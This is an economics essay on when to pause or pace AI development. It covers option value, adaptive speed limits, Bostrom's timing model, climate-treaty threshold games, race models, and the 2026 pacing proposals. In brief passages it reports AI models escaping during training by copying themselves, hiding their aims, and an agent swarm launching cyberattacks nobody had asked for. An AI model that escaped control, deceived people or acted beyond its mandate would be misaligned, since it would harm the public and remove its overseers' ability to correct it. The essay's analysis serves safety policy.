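Economic dependence builds up gradually. A tax office that hands its work to AI can at first take the work back, but eventually the staff who knew how to do it leave and nobody trains replacements. In the earlier numerical example, waiting became the better choice once cancelling the project cost more than 4. Growing dependence raises the cost of cancelling, so a step that was cheap to reverse at first may become expensive later.

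A training run is different, because a developer can save its progress, stop and resume later. Pausing delays the run but does not commit the developer to anything, and the developer can use whatever it learns during the pause when training resumes.

A developer can stop a training run only while the model is confined to the developer's machines. If the model copied itself elsewhere before anyone noticed, the step that allowed this could no longer be reversed. The case for waiting is therefore strongest before steps that may be irreversible, such as publishing weights or giving a system wide access to computers and money. It also applies to training if a system could escape during training.

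### Where the information comes from

Economists who model AI regulation make different assumptions about how people learn. Acemoglu and Lensman, in *Regulating transformative technologies* (2024), assume learning by waiting, while Gans, in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (2025), assumes learning by doing.

The numerical example shows how much this choice matters. The project yields 2 in the first period, then gains 10 or loses 12 with equal probability. In the table, "reversible" means that the planner can cancel the project at no cost after one period, before any loss occurs.

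| How people learn | Harm | Going ahead now | Waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| By waiting | Irreversible | 1 | 5 |
| By waiting | Reversible | 7 | 5 |
| By doing | Irreversible | 1 | 0 |
| By doing | Reversible | 7 | 0 |

Waiting is better only if the harm is irreversible and the planner learns more as time passes. If the planner can learn only by going ahead, waiting means learning nothing and giving up the early benefit.

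Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, believes that AI has moved from learning by doing towards learning by waiting. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that a pause made little sense when campaigners proposed one in 2023, because nobody could have used the time well. Models then could not act coherently as agents or seriously deceive people, so studying them to prevent such behaviour would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what goes wrong.

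An earlier essay, *The Checklist*, also says that safety work depends heavily on access to the most advanced technology, and gives this as a reason for staying close to the frontier. Both essays imply that someone has to build a stronger system before anyone can study its faults. Researchers can then learn from that system for some time without building anything stronger. A pause should therefore yield the most information just after a new capability appears, and less as researchers run out of things to learn from existing systems.

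The forest case is still different, because knowledge of rare plants may improve no matter what the planner does. Just by waiting, researchers learn little about an AI system that hides its aims, so they have to study it actively, which requires computing power.

If people can learn only by doing, they can start small, and in the earlier example a trial at a tenth of full size was worth 4.6. That figure assumed that a tenth of the project could do only a tenth of the damage. An AI system that escapes from a small test might do as much harm as one that escapes from a finished product. If the technology is bad and the trial then causes the full loss with probability q, the trial is worth

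4.6 − 5.4q

With q at 10 percent, this is still 4.1. Once q exceeds two thirds, the trial is worth less than going ahead at full scale, because the trial carries most of the danger and brings in little of the early benefit. Good containment therefore lets developers learn by doing at little risk.

### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning in one model. A technology is either good or bad, and nobody knows which. In each period a firm decides how far to scale up the technology, and it can never reverse the increase. A larger scale brings more benefit if the technology is good and more harm if it is bad. The firm and a regulator learn as the scale grows and as time passes, and some side effects may appear only once the scale is large enough and enough time has passed.

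The firm knows at least as much as the regulator, but it is more willing to take risks than society because it captures extra gains or avoids part of the harm. In the numerical example, suppose that information comes with time and the firm would bear only 3 of the loss of 12. The firm goes ahead, because that is worth 5.5 to it and waiting is worth 5. For society, going ahead is worth only 1, compared with 5 for waiting. Any firm that would bear less than a third of the loss would make the same choice.

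Koh and Sanguanmoo's remedy is an adaptive speed limit, which caps the scale the firm may reach in each period. The regulator sets the cap by working out how fast it would scale the technology if it controlled the firm but had only its own information. The firm pays no penalty at or below the cap and an unlimited penalty above it. The regulator revises the cap as it learns more. In the example where people learn only by doing, the regulator could allow the trial at a tenth of full size, then permit full scale if the news was good and no further growth if it was bad.

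They prove that no other rule gives society a better worst-case guarantee across all the ways the firm might learn and all the preferences the model allows. If the firm knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, the regulator can't do better than follow its own preferred path. If the firm knows more, it may choose to stay below the cap. Because the firm likes risk more than society does, any danger great enough to make it hold back is also great enough for society to benefit from its restraint. Of the rules with that guarantee, this is also the only one the regulator would never have reason to replace later, if the technology has a finite number of possible scales.

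The proof shows what form the rule should take but not how strict it should be. The regulator has to start with a probability that the technology is bad, and the experts' estimates for AI differ by a factor of almost 10,000. The model also has only one firm, so it can't show what happens if a rival ignores the limit. It fits irreversible harm that grows with the scale of use better than a sudden loss of control, after which the regulator could no longer enforce anything. If the firm could scale back at no cost, the regulator would have much less reason to limit it in advance, since it could order a withdrawal after bad news.

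Koh and Sanguanmoo consider the 2023 call for a pause premature in hindsight, because stronger systems have not caused significant harm and people have learned a great deal from building them. The lack of harm is weak support for this view, since there would most likely have been no harm even if the risk had been one in five. Amodei's argument about what researchers could have done during a pause is stronger.

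### Time to learn and time to protect

Waiting can also help even if nobody learns whether the technology is good or bad. Suppose safety researchers use the time to lower the chance of the bad result from 50 to 25 percent. Going ahead afterwards is then worth 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 12, or 4.5, almost as much as waiting for perfect information. Waiting is better than going ahead at once if the research lowers that chance below about 41 percent.

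This gain comes from better protection, so it is not quasi-option value, which comes from information. Information is valuable because a planner who gets bad news can refuse to go ahead. A planner who has only gained protection must still decide based on the average result, and goes ahead if that average is good. If a company would continue whatever its tests showed, information would be worthless to it, and only protection could justify the wait.

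Research must also be productive enough for the extra time to matter, as in Gan's model. Of the four options for slowing AI that Gan takes from the AI Futures Project, the simplest is a pause in which companies use all their computing power to serve customers. The pause would give governments and outside researchers time, but the companies would do no safety research, and their existing systems would stay in use.

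Another option reserves at least 70 percent of computing power for customers and 25 percent for published safety research, which leaves at most 5 percent for making systems more capable. A third requires companies to do their AI research with models that are nine months old, which weakens the feedback from better AI to faster research. The last option caps each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe at, for example, 1 percent a month. A company that stayed at that cap for a year would still have an 11 percent chance of causing one, and three such companies together would have a 30 percent chance.

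The best time for a pause is also disputed. Koh and Sanguanmoo add protection to their model by letting a bad technology become good over time, but more slowly at larger scales. This favours waiting early, while the technology is small. Gan considers the opposite case, where safety research becomes more productive as AI improves, so a month of research late in development would protect people more than a month at the beginning. But a late pause cannot reduce the danger people have already faced. Amodei's account of the models of 2023 supports a later pause, though it gives no reason to expect the next generation to be as safe to study as the present one.

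### Deaths, leads and danger during the delay

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has made the most detailed case that waiting can do more harm than good. His paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares building AI far beyond human ability to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and such an AI might cure disease and reverse ageing.

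In Bostrom's simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, they would die at the rate of healthy 20-year-olds today and live for about 1,400 more years. If launching it kills everyone with probability x, life expectancy rises as long as

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below 97 percent. The result depends mostly on the 1,400 years. If AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent. It also depends on counting distant years in full. With a discount rate of 3 percent a year, the original limit falls from 97 to 44 percent.

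People of different ages would also choose differently. If AI added 20 years to everyone's life, someone with 8 years left could gain from accepting a risk of up to 71 percent, but someone with 60 years left could gain only if the risk were no more than 25 percent. A launch can therefore be worthwhile on average even though many young people would have good reason to refuse it.

Bostrom then assumes that safety work reduces the risk over time. The table uses the same 40 and 1,400 years, with no discounting and a risk that starts at 50 percent and falls by a constant proportion each year.

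| Fall in risk each year | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

The best delay is longest when safety research progresses at a moderate rate. If research hardly reduces the risk, people die during the wait for little benefit, and if it reduces the risk very fast, a short wait is enough. Bostrom finds the same pattern and concludes that the best delay is usually a single-digit number of years. For many settings, he favours moving quickly to a very capable system and then pausing briefly before fully deploying it. The pause would let researchers study the actual system, but this strategy assumes that building it is much less dangerous than deploying it.

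The model also overstates the harm of short delays, because it assumes that everyone faces the same constant chance of dying. An average of 40 remaining years then implies that 2.5 percent of people die each year. The actual rate is about 0.8 percent (170,000 deaths a day), because most people are still young. If the risk from AI is 20 percent, a year's delay has to lower it by about 1.9 percentage points to be worthwhile at the model's death rate, but by only about half a point at the actual rate. Amodei believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and a large reduction would easily meet either requirement.

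Bostrom considers only people who are already alive. He notes that if someone also counts future generations, even very long delays can be best, provided they make extinction less likely. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom reads the paper as mostly an argument for rushing ahead and calls that position abhorrent. The 97 percent figure shows only that a very large gain in lifespan can outweigh almost any danger if average life expectancy is all that counts, not that anyone should accept such a risk.

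Another possible cost of waiting is that someone else goes ahead. Suppose that a rival does so during the wait with probability ρ, and that everyone shares the second-period result, whoever started the project. The rival's project is worth −1 on average to a planner who waits, so waiting is worth

5(1 − ρ) − ρ = 5 − 6ρ

Waiting is better than going ahead only while ρ is below two thirds. If the rival only takes over a building site, the limit is 80 percent, because the planner loses the opportunity but does not share the damage.

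The limit is lower still for a developer who claims to be more careful than the rival. If the chance of the bad result is 40 percent when this developer goes ahead and 50 percent when the rival does, going ahead is worth 3.2 and waiting is worth 6 − 7ρ, so waiting is better only if ρ is below 40 percent. Every developer who believes it is more careful than its rivals therefore has a reason to hurry, although they can't all be right.

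The size of ρ depends on how long the wait lasts. The AI Futures Project, as cited by Gan, estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, which would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. On these figures, the leading country could fairly safely pause for a few months but not for several years. Individual companies have less room to wait. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a consensus among developers that a slowdown may soon be necessary but that no company can risk slowing down alone. Anthropic has said that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" (quoted at second hand in Downes's 2026 commentary on *We Must Pace the Frontier*).

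Existing systems also remain dangerous during a pause. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), developers can stop and resume at any time, safety advances at a steady speed, and disaster is possible whenever the strongest system is ahead of safety. Suppose they start level and safety advances half as fast as AI at full speed. After a year at full speed, developers would have to pause for a year to let safety catch up, and disaster would be possible throughout both years. If safety advanced only a quarter as fast, the pause would have to last three years. In this model, keeping to the pace of safety from the start is better than pausing later because it avoids the danger altogether.

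### The proposals to slow down in 2026

In June 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, compared AI development to driving a car with only a gas pedal. He said of a brake that "surely at some point in the future we might want that option" (Quartz, 2026). In July, according to Fortune (2026), more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the United States government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary.

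The signatories were asking for an option, and the numerical example gives a rough idea of its value. Suppose that going ahead reveals whether the project is good, and that a brake can stop a bad project before any loss with probability b. Going ahead is then worth 1 + 6b. A brake that always works raises this value from 1 to 7, and one that works two times in three raises it to 5, the same as waiting for free information. Having a brake forgoes no benefits until someone uses it, so the case for building one is stronger than the case for any particular pause. But the case for a brake depends on people recognising the danger while the brake still works.

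Amodei's September essay goes further and calls for slower progress now, for two reasons. Since about the summer, AI has been advancing much faster because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. And a swarm of OpenAI agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The damage was small, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

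Amodei proposes three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which Anthropic committed to do on its own. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Training would continue throughout, but companies would have to take enough time to make their models safe and let evaluators confirm it. Fudenberg and Koh report that the heads of several other American AI companies soon expressed support.

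In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) in November again rejected a complete halt as infeasible and undesirable, and proposed legislation that would include a limit on how fast AI systems can improve themselves. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Pacing 2.0* that Anthropic already uses a 14-day version of this limit internally. To match the rule that Koh and Sanguanmoo derive, such a limit would have to tighten or loosen depending on what evaluators find.

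Several critics doubt the motives behind these proposals. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests that a race costing billions of dollars may be a poor sales pitch. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* reports that China has called the plan a "Cold War tactic". These suspicions don't show that waiting is worthless, since a company may well profit from a slowdown that also makes people safer, but they make it harder to persuade a rival to wait too.

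Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that people could not build AI safely. If the company is already almost certain that they can, few test results could change its mind, so the information gained by waiting would have little value and the extra time would serve mainly for protection.

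The political scientist Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay that sale. Amodei compares the embedded evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks, and Karpf replies that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. Koh and Sanguanmoo's result supports Karpf, since their speed limit works only because the firm can't gain by exceeding it. Without the backing of penalties, evaluators could still tell the public and rival companies what a developer was doing, but the developer could carry on despite bad findings.

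## Whether a feared catastrophe stops free-riding

A speed limit like Koh and Sanguanmoo's needs a regulator that can punish firms for breaking it. No single regulator has that power over the countries that emit greenhouse gases, or over AI developers in rival countries. Each country or developer bears the full cost of its own restraint but shares the benefit with everyone else, so each has a reason to free-ride by leaving restraint to others. The prospect of a catastrophe might change that, because free-riders would suffer too. In climate treaties, whether it does depends on how precisely countries know where the danger starts. In AI races, it also depends on what developers expect their rivals to do.

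### A known threshold and an unknown one

*Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (Barrett, 2013) compares treaties to avoid a catastrophe when countries know the threshold and when they don't, a difference that matters a great deal.

Suppose ten countries can each cut emissions by two units, at a cost of 1 per unit, and a catastrophe would cost each country 4. Everyone knows that it takes all 20 units to avoid the catastrophe. If a country expects the other nine to do their part, it can't free-ride on their cuts, because the catastrophe will happen without its own two units. It therefore chooses to spend 2 on cutting emissions rather than lose 4.

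Full cuts are therefore an equilibrium, an outcome that no country can improve on by changing only its own choice. Doing nothing is also an equilibrium, since a country that acts alone pays 2 and suffers the catastrophe anyway. Economists call this a coordination game. The countries all prefer full cuts and need only enough trust that the others will cut too, which a treaty can supply.

Now suppose the required total is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 20. Each unit cut then lowers the chance of catastrophe by one twentieth. The cut costs the country that makes it 1, but is worth only 0.2 to that country and 2 to all ten together. Every country does better by cutting nothing, whatever the others do, so the catastrophe happens and each loses 4. If they had all cut in full, each would have lost only 2. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player's best choice leaves all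 of them worse off than if they had cooperated.

The change from one game to the other is abrupt. If the required total is equally likely to be 18, 19 or 20, full cuts are still an equilibrium. With four possible values, from 17 to 20, a country that expects full cuts from the others is no better or worse off for making its own, and with five possible values cooperation collapses.

Uncertainty about the size of the loss has no such effect. If each country is equally likely to lose 1 or 7 in the catastrophe, the average loss is still 4, and countries that care about averages behave as before. Barrett finds that this holds in general, and that it makes little difference to cooperation whether the probability distribution has thin or fat tails, even though the shape of the tail could determine how much a single planner should spend in Weitzman's theory.

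A large enough loss does stop free-riding. If each country would lose more than 20 in the catastrophe, cutting a unit is worth more than 1 to the country that cuts it, so self-interest is enough, even when the threshold could lie anywhere from 1 to 20. For any loss between 2 and 20, the ten countries would want to prevent the catastrophe as a group, but each acting in its own interest would let it happen.

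### What players did in the laboratory

The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested this theory with real people, and their first results, in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), matched it. Fear of a known threshold made cooperation almost certain, even when players didn't know how much they would lose by crossing it. Cooperation collapsed when they didn't know where the threshold was.

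*Negotiating to Avoid "Gradual" versus "Dangerous" Climate Change* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) added a comparison with a game that had no threshold. Three hundred students at the University of Magdeburg played in groups of ten. Each could contribute up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 and ten expensive ones at €1. Each chip contributed earned every member of the group €0.05. In two of the three versions, every player also lost €15 if the group's contributions fell short of a threshold. The threshold was 150 chips in one version and equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200 in the other. Players first proposed a group target and pledged a contribution, neither of which was binding, and then decided what to contribute.

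When players knew that the threshold was 150, groups contributed 151 chips on average, and eight groups out of ten avoided the catastrophe. When they knew only that it was between 100 and 200, groups contributed 77 on average. Nine groups were certain to suffer the catastrophe, and the tenth reduced its chance of catastrophe by only 7 percent. With no threshold, the average was 49. An uncertain threshold therefore made people contribute more than they did with none, which would help with gradual warming, but not nearly enough to prevent the catastrophe.

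When the threshold was uncertain, players on average proposed a group target of 166 chips, more than twice what the group contributed. Governments have similarly agreed on limits to warming while their emissions kept rising.

In a second 2014 paper, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg varied the width of the range. The table shows what one player would lose by withholding an expensive chip if everyone else cooperated fully. Withholding it saves €1.

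| Chips required | Loss from withholding one chip | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | None | 18% |

In theory, cooperation should fail once the range is wider than 15.8 chips, because withholding a chip then saves more than it costs. Behaviour changed where predicted. With a range of 145 to 155, the six groups that were not certain of safety still had at least a 30 percent chance of it, while with a range of 140 to 160, no group had any chance. The results for the narrowest and widest ranges match those in the other 2014 paper and probably come from the same groups, so the two papers do not provide independent evidence on those ranges.

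The games also made cooperation easier in some ways than it is in real negotiations. All the players were equally rich, and they knew the exact range and that every value in it was equally likely. But they played for real only once, so nobody could respond to cheating by withdrawing cooperation later, as countries can.

The uncertainty about climate thresholds is much wider than the narrowest ranges in the table. For the polar ice sheets, Barrett and Dannenberg cite a range of 350 to 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide. They hope that better science will narrow such ranges, but caution that warning signals may come too late to act on. In the meantime, they argue, countries need a penalty that people impose, because the threat of catastrophe is too uncertain to deter anyone. They point to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, as an example to follow, since it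 restricts trade to enforce cooperation.

### From shared emissions to a race

Much of the debate about AI assumes a prisoner's dilemma. In *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a philosophy teacher says that students who understand the argument for existential risk ask why anyone is still building AI. The usual answer is that developers are in an arms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual work people can, and whoever stops will lose the race.

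Barrett's theory gives some support to that answer. The takeover threshold is unknown and has no agreed scale, so fear of it should do little to prevent free-riding. The possible exception is a loss so large that self-interest alone would prevent free-riding, but extinction may not qualify. On Jones's figures, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth only $100,000 to the person who faces it. Even an executive who valued their own life a thousand times as highly would accept that risk for a gain of more than $100 million. The founder of a leading AI company could well expect such a gain, while the other eight billion people would bear the same risk and have no say in the decision.

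The climate game adds up every country's cuts, so each country's effort contributes to safety. The danger from AI depends largely on the most capable system, and nine developers who hold back may achieve nothing if the tenth goes ahead. The climate game cannot represent this whatever numbers go into it, so economists have had to model AI as a race. Fear slows the race in some of their models but not in others.

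### A catastrophe that cancels out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives the bleakest answer. Two players race to deploy AGI, and the game ends when one of them does. Let V be the value of the prize, I the cost of deploying, D the loss to each player from a catastrophe, and π the chance that the system is safe. If the winner takes the whole prize, the payoffs are

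first to deploy: πV − (1 − π)D − I

second: −(1 − π)D

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares going first with coming second. The player should go first whenever πV is greater than I, however large the catastrophe would be.

Suppose the prize is 50, deployment costs 9 and the system is safe with a probability of 90 percent.

| Loss from catastrophe (D) | Going first | Rival goes first | Nobody deploys |
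|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 26 | −10 | 0 |
| 250 | 11 | −25 | 0 |
| 1,000 | −64 | −100 | 0 |

Going first is always worth 36 more than coming second. When D is 1,000, a player expects to lose 64 by deploying but deploys anyway, because the alternative is to lose 100. Tan calls the range of prizes where this happens the "suicide region". In the example it runs from 10, where going first starts to beat coming second, to 121, where deployment would be worthwhile for its own sake. A larger D raises only the upper limit, so a worse catastrophe makes the region wider.

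Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A country that refrains from a first strike survives if its enemy refrains too, so it has more reason to hold back when war would be more destructive. In the AI race, a developer that holds back is still exposed to whatever its rival deploys.

This contrast depends on what each player expects the other to do, as the last column of the table shows. With D at 250, each player would gain 11 by deploying even if the rival never did, but the two together would lose 14, so they face a prisoner's dilemma. With D at 1,000, a player who was sure that the rival would hold back would hold back too, since 0 is better than −64. The players are then in a coordination game again, like countries that know the threshold. A large enough catastrophe therefore makes mutual restraint an equilibrium, and Tan reports that Abraham, Kavner and Moon reached the same conclusion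 in a 2025 model. Tan replies that their model describes the choice before a race begins, and that once the race is under way, each player has to assume that the other will go ahead.

That is a strong assumption. Suppose instead that a player thinks the rival will deploy with probability q if given the chance. With D at 1,000, the player's expected loss is 100q from waiting and 64 from going first, so the player should wait if q is below 64 percent. With D at 10,000, that threshold rises to about 96 percent. The size of the catastrophe therefore affects the decision unless the player is certain that the rival will deploy.

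The cancellation also requires the risk to be the same whoever goes first. Suppose a developer believes that its own system has a 90 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 80 percent. With D at 1,000, going first is then worth an extra 100, which Tan calls the "saviour premium", and this would justify deployment even if the prize were worth nothing. The premium grows with D, so if each developer distrusts the other's safety work, those most afraid of catastrophe have the strongest reason to hurry. If the developer instead gave its rival's system a 95 percent chance of being safe, the same term would count against going first, and the prize would have to exceed about 66 instead of 10.

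The third condition is that the winner takes all, and it is the one Tan most wants to change. In the example, if the loser received 40 percent of the prize of 50, a player would gain nothing by going first. Tan therefore favours treaties that share the proceeds of AGI. With D at 1,000, the loser would have to receive 48 percent for the players to delay deployment until it benefits them jointly, and this share approaches half as D grows.

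Tan also proposes that developers deposit money and forfeit it if they deploy without a safety certificate. To reflect the harm to both players, the deposit would have to be twice the cost of the catastrophe. Tan concedes that nobody could deposit enough to cover a global catastrophe, but argues that smaller deposits would still deter some unsafe deployments. In this model, a minor AI disaster would not slow the race, because it would not change the prize.

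### Firms that can slow down and speed up again

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, progress raises a firm's own profits and lowers its rival's, and a disaster again ends the profits of both. Fear of disaster can still slow the firms down, because in this model they can pause and resume, so each can respond to what the other has done.

Some invented numbers show how the result comes about. Suppose full-speed progress raises a firm's profits at a rate of 20 percent a year and reduces its rival's at 10 percent a year. Safety advances at half AI's maximum speed, and disaster has a constant hazard rate whenever the stronger system is ahead of safety.

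If both firms race, their profits grow by 10 percent a year, the difference between the two effects. If both advance only as fast as safety does, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, profits grow by 5 percent a year without any danger. Racing therefore adds five percentage points of growth but brings the hazard. If the hazard is below 5 percent a year, both firms are better off racing, and no promise to pace would last.

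Between 5 and 10 percent a year, both firms prefer pacing, but racing is still an equilibrium because a firm that slows down while its rival keeps going loses its lead and gains only a short period of safety. The outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

When the hazard is above 10 percent a year, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium. A firm that slows to the speed of safety gives up 10 of the 20 points of growth it would get at full speed. If the firm is in the lead, slowing down also removes a hazard larger than those 10 points until the rival catches up, so the firm gains even if the rival never slows down.

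This is the more hopeful result, but it holds only under certain conditions. If AI is already far ahead of safety, the firms may race even at a high hazard, because the pause needed would be too long. In the example, with a discount rate of 12 percent and a hazard of 6 percent a year, two firms that start level will pause only if safety can catch up within about 15 months. With a hazard of 15 percent a year, the limit is nearly six years.

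The firms must also be able to see each other's progress. Companies use new systems internally before they release them, so a firm that secretly races builds a lead before its rival can respond. With the same discount rate and a hazard of 6 percent, pacing would survive a delay of up to three years between a system's development and its release. At 5.5 percent the limit is about 18 months, and it reaches zero as the hazard falls to 5 percent. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators placed inside companies could help by revealing progress before release.

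Finally, the model assumes that both firms know the hazard. If one firm's leaders believed it was 1 percent a year and the other's believed it was 20 percent, the first firm would race. Disagreement about the danger can therefore prevent restraint. By contrast, uncertainty about the size of the loss made no difference to the countries in Barrett's model, which all shared the same estimate of it.

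### Which race this is

Tan's model predicts a rush, while Fudenberg and Koh's permits restraint. The catastrophe affects all developers in both models, so the difference is better explained by whether developers can pause and resume. In Tan's model, a player who waits permanently gives the decision to the rival. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can hold back, watch, and start again if the rival does not hold back too, and the threat of starting again helps keep the rival restrained.

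The size of the prize for coming first works in the same direction. In Tan's model, the player who comes second gets nothing, so there is no reward for waiting. In the other model, the firm that falls behind still makes money and can catch up. The hazard in that model depends on the strongest system, so the leader controls it for as long as it leads. A leader in Tan's model who declines to deploy has no such control, because the rival's deployment would be just as dangerous.

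Competition between AI companies currently looks more like Fudenberg and Koh's model, because several companies sell rival systems at once, overtake one another and keep their customers. It could come to resemble Tan's if automated research gave one developer a lead that nobody could close, or if governments came to believe it would. Monitoring might not prevent this shift. Tan expects a developer that can see its rivals are far behind to take more care, but one that sees a rival about to win may deploy an unsafe system first. If so, mutual restraint is easiest to arrange while no one is close to a decisive lead, when the danger is also hardest to demonstrate.

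### How many racers

The models of Tan and of Fudenberg and Koh have two players, while *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) lets the number of firms vary. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but takes time. When the same total resources are split among more firms, each firm puts a larger share of its resources into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

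Above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in an interview with UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so the firm may as well race and hope to win. This is the same cancellation as Tan's, in a model where firms also choose how much safety to buy.

The number of players matters in the climate game too, because larger players bear more of the harm they cause. If the ten countries merged into two blocs of five, each bloc would lose 20 in a catastrophe, so one unit of cuts would be worth 1 to it, the same as the cost. A single world government would gain 2 from each unit and make all the cuts. This applies less well to AI companies, because if two of them merged, most of the harm would still fall on people outside the company. However, companies would have less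 reason to rush if there were fewer of them.

More resources per firm always make AGI arrive sooner, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that the effect on the risk of doom reverses at the critical market size. With few firms, extra resources may go into safety as well as speed, so a policy that restricts computing power could make AGI more dangerous when it arrives. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. The economists also see merit in a public AI project that puts safety first, since private firms might respond by being more careful.

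In their model, if one company can convincingly commit to a slower, safer path, its competitors should also slow down, and all of them may be better off. Bueno de Mesquita adds that this gives companies a selfish reason to ask for regulation, because a rule that binds everyone relieves the pressure to cut corners. This incentive could explain why some executives warn about AI and ask for rules while investing billions in building it.

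### An agreed limit in place of a known threshold

If nobody knows where the real threshold lies, developers could choose a limit themselves and treat it as the threshold. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed something like this in November 2026. *People must remain in control of the future* argues that people should limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to themselves. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the two want AI labs to agree on these limits and to have safeguards in place before each step up. The limits would rise over time, and Downes (2026), in a commentary on the essay, says the proposal amounts to having no limits.

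A limit that rises only when safety improves can still be useful, however. It is close to the pacing strategy in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms hold their position until safety catches up. Its usefulness depends on whether developers can measure the limit and have a reason to respect it.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as a measure of intelligence. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of its training. Lower is better, and a perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions are about as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely words. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers it a good candidate for one such measure and thanks OpenAI for publishing its own figures despite a real disadvantage to itself. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures give competitors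 a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. This helps mutual restraint, because firms can respond only to progress they can see.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures too, as pretraining loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity. By his account, Pachocki wants each lab to adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and to cross each limit only after its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour has reached a set milestone. Kaplan offers to work on shared measures but objects to using loss as a limit. He argues that it misses much of what makes models capable, that labs could easily game it, and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write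 code.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives some evidence of how much progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. Ivanov studied reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on a capabilities index rose 52 percent as fast as they did at the frontier of such models (95 percent interval, 35 to 75 percent). If the same holds for the leading companies, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts the result would transfer neatly, especially since companies under a cap would put more effort into improving their models in other ways.

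Even a perfect measure would leave countries with an incentive to free-ride. Suppose the ten countries that don't know the threshold agree to cut all 20 units. A country that withholds one unit raises the chance of catastrophe by 5 percent, an expected loss to itself of 0.2, but saves 1. The agreement doesn't remove this incentive, because catastrophe depends on crossing the real threshold, whatever target the countries agreed on. Consistent with this, players in the experiments who faced the widest range of possible thresholds proposed ambitious targets, but only 18 percent gave as much as they had pledged.

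The agreed limit works only if someone supplies the missing penalty, which in the example must be at least 0.8 for each unit withheld. Governments could impose it, as they did with trade restrictions to protect the ozone layer. Rivals could also impose it by returning to racing when anyone exceeds the limit. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, below a certain hazard, this threat can sustain permanent pacing from a safe start exactly when both firms prefer permanent pacing to permanent racing. The agreed limit is then useful because it defines what counts as a breach.

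Carrying out the threat is dangerous because it would restart the race that the agreement was meant to prevent. The threat is also hard to use against small or ambiguous breaches. If a company stays under a perplexity cap but makes its models much more capable through reinforcement learning, its rivals have to decide whether it has broken the agreement. If they let it pass, the cap no longer restrains anyone, but if they respond by racing, every company could abandon restraint over one disputed measurement.
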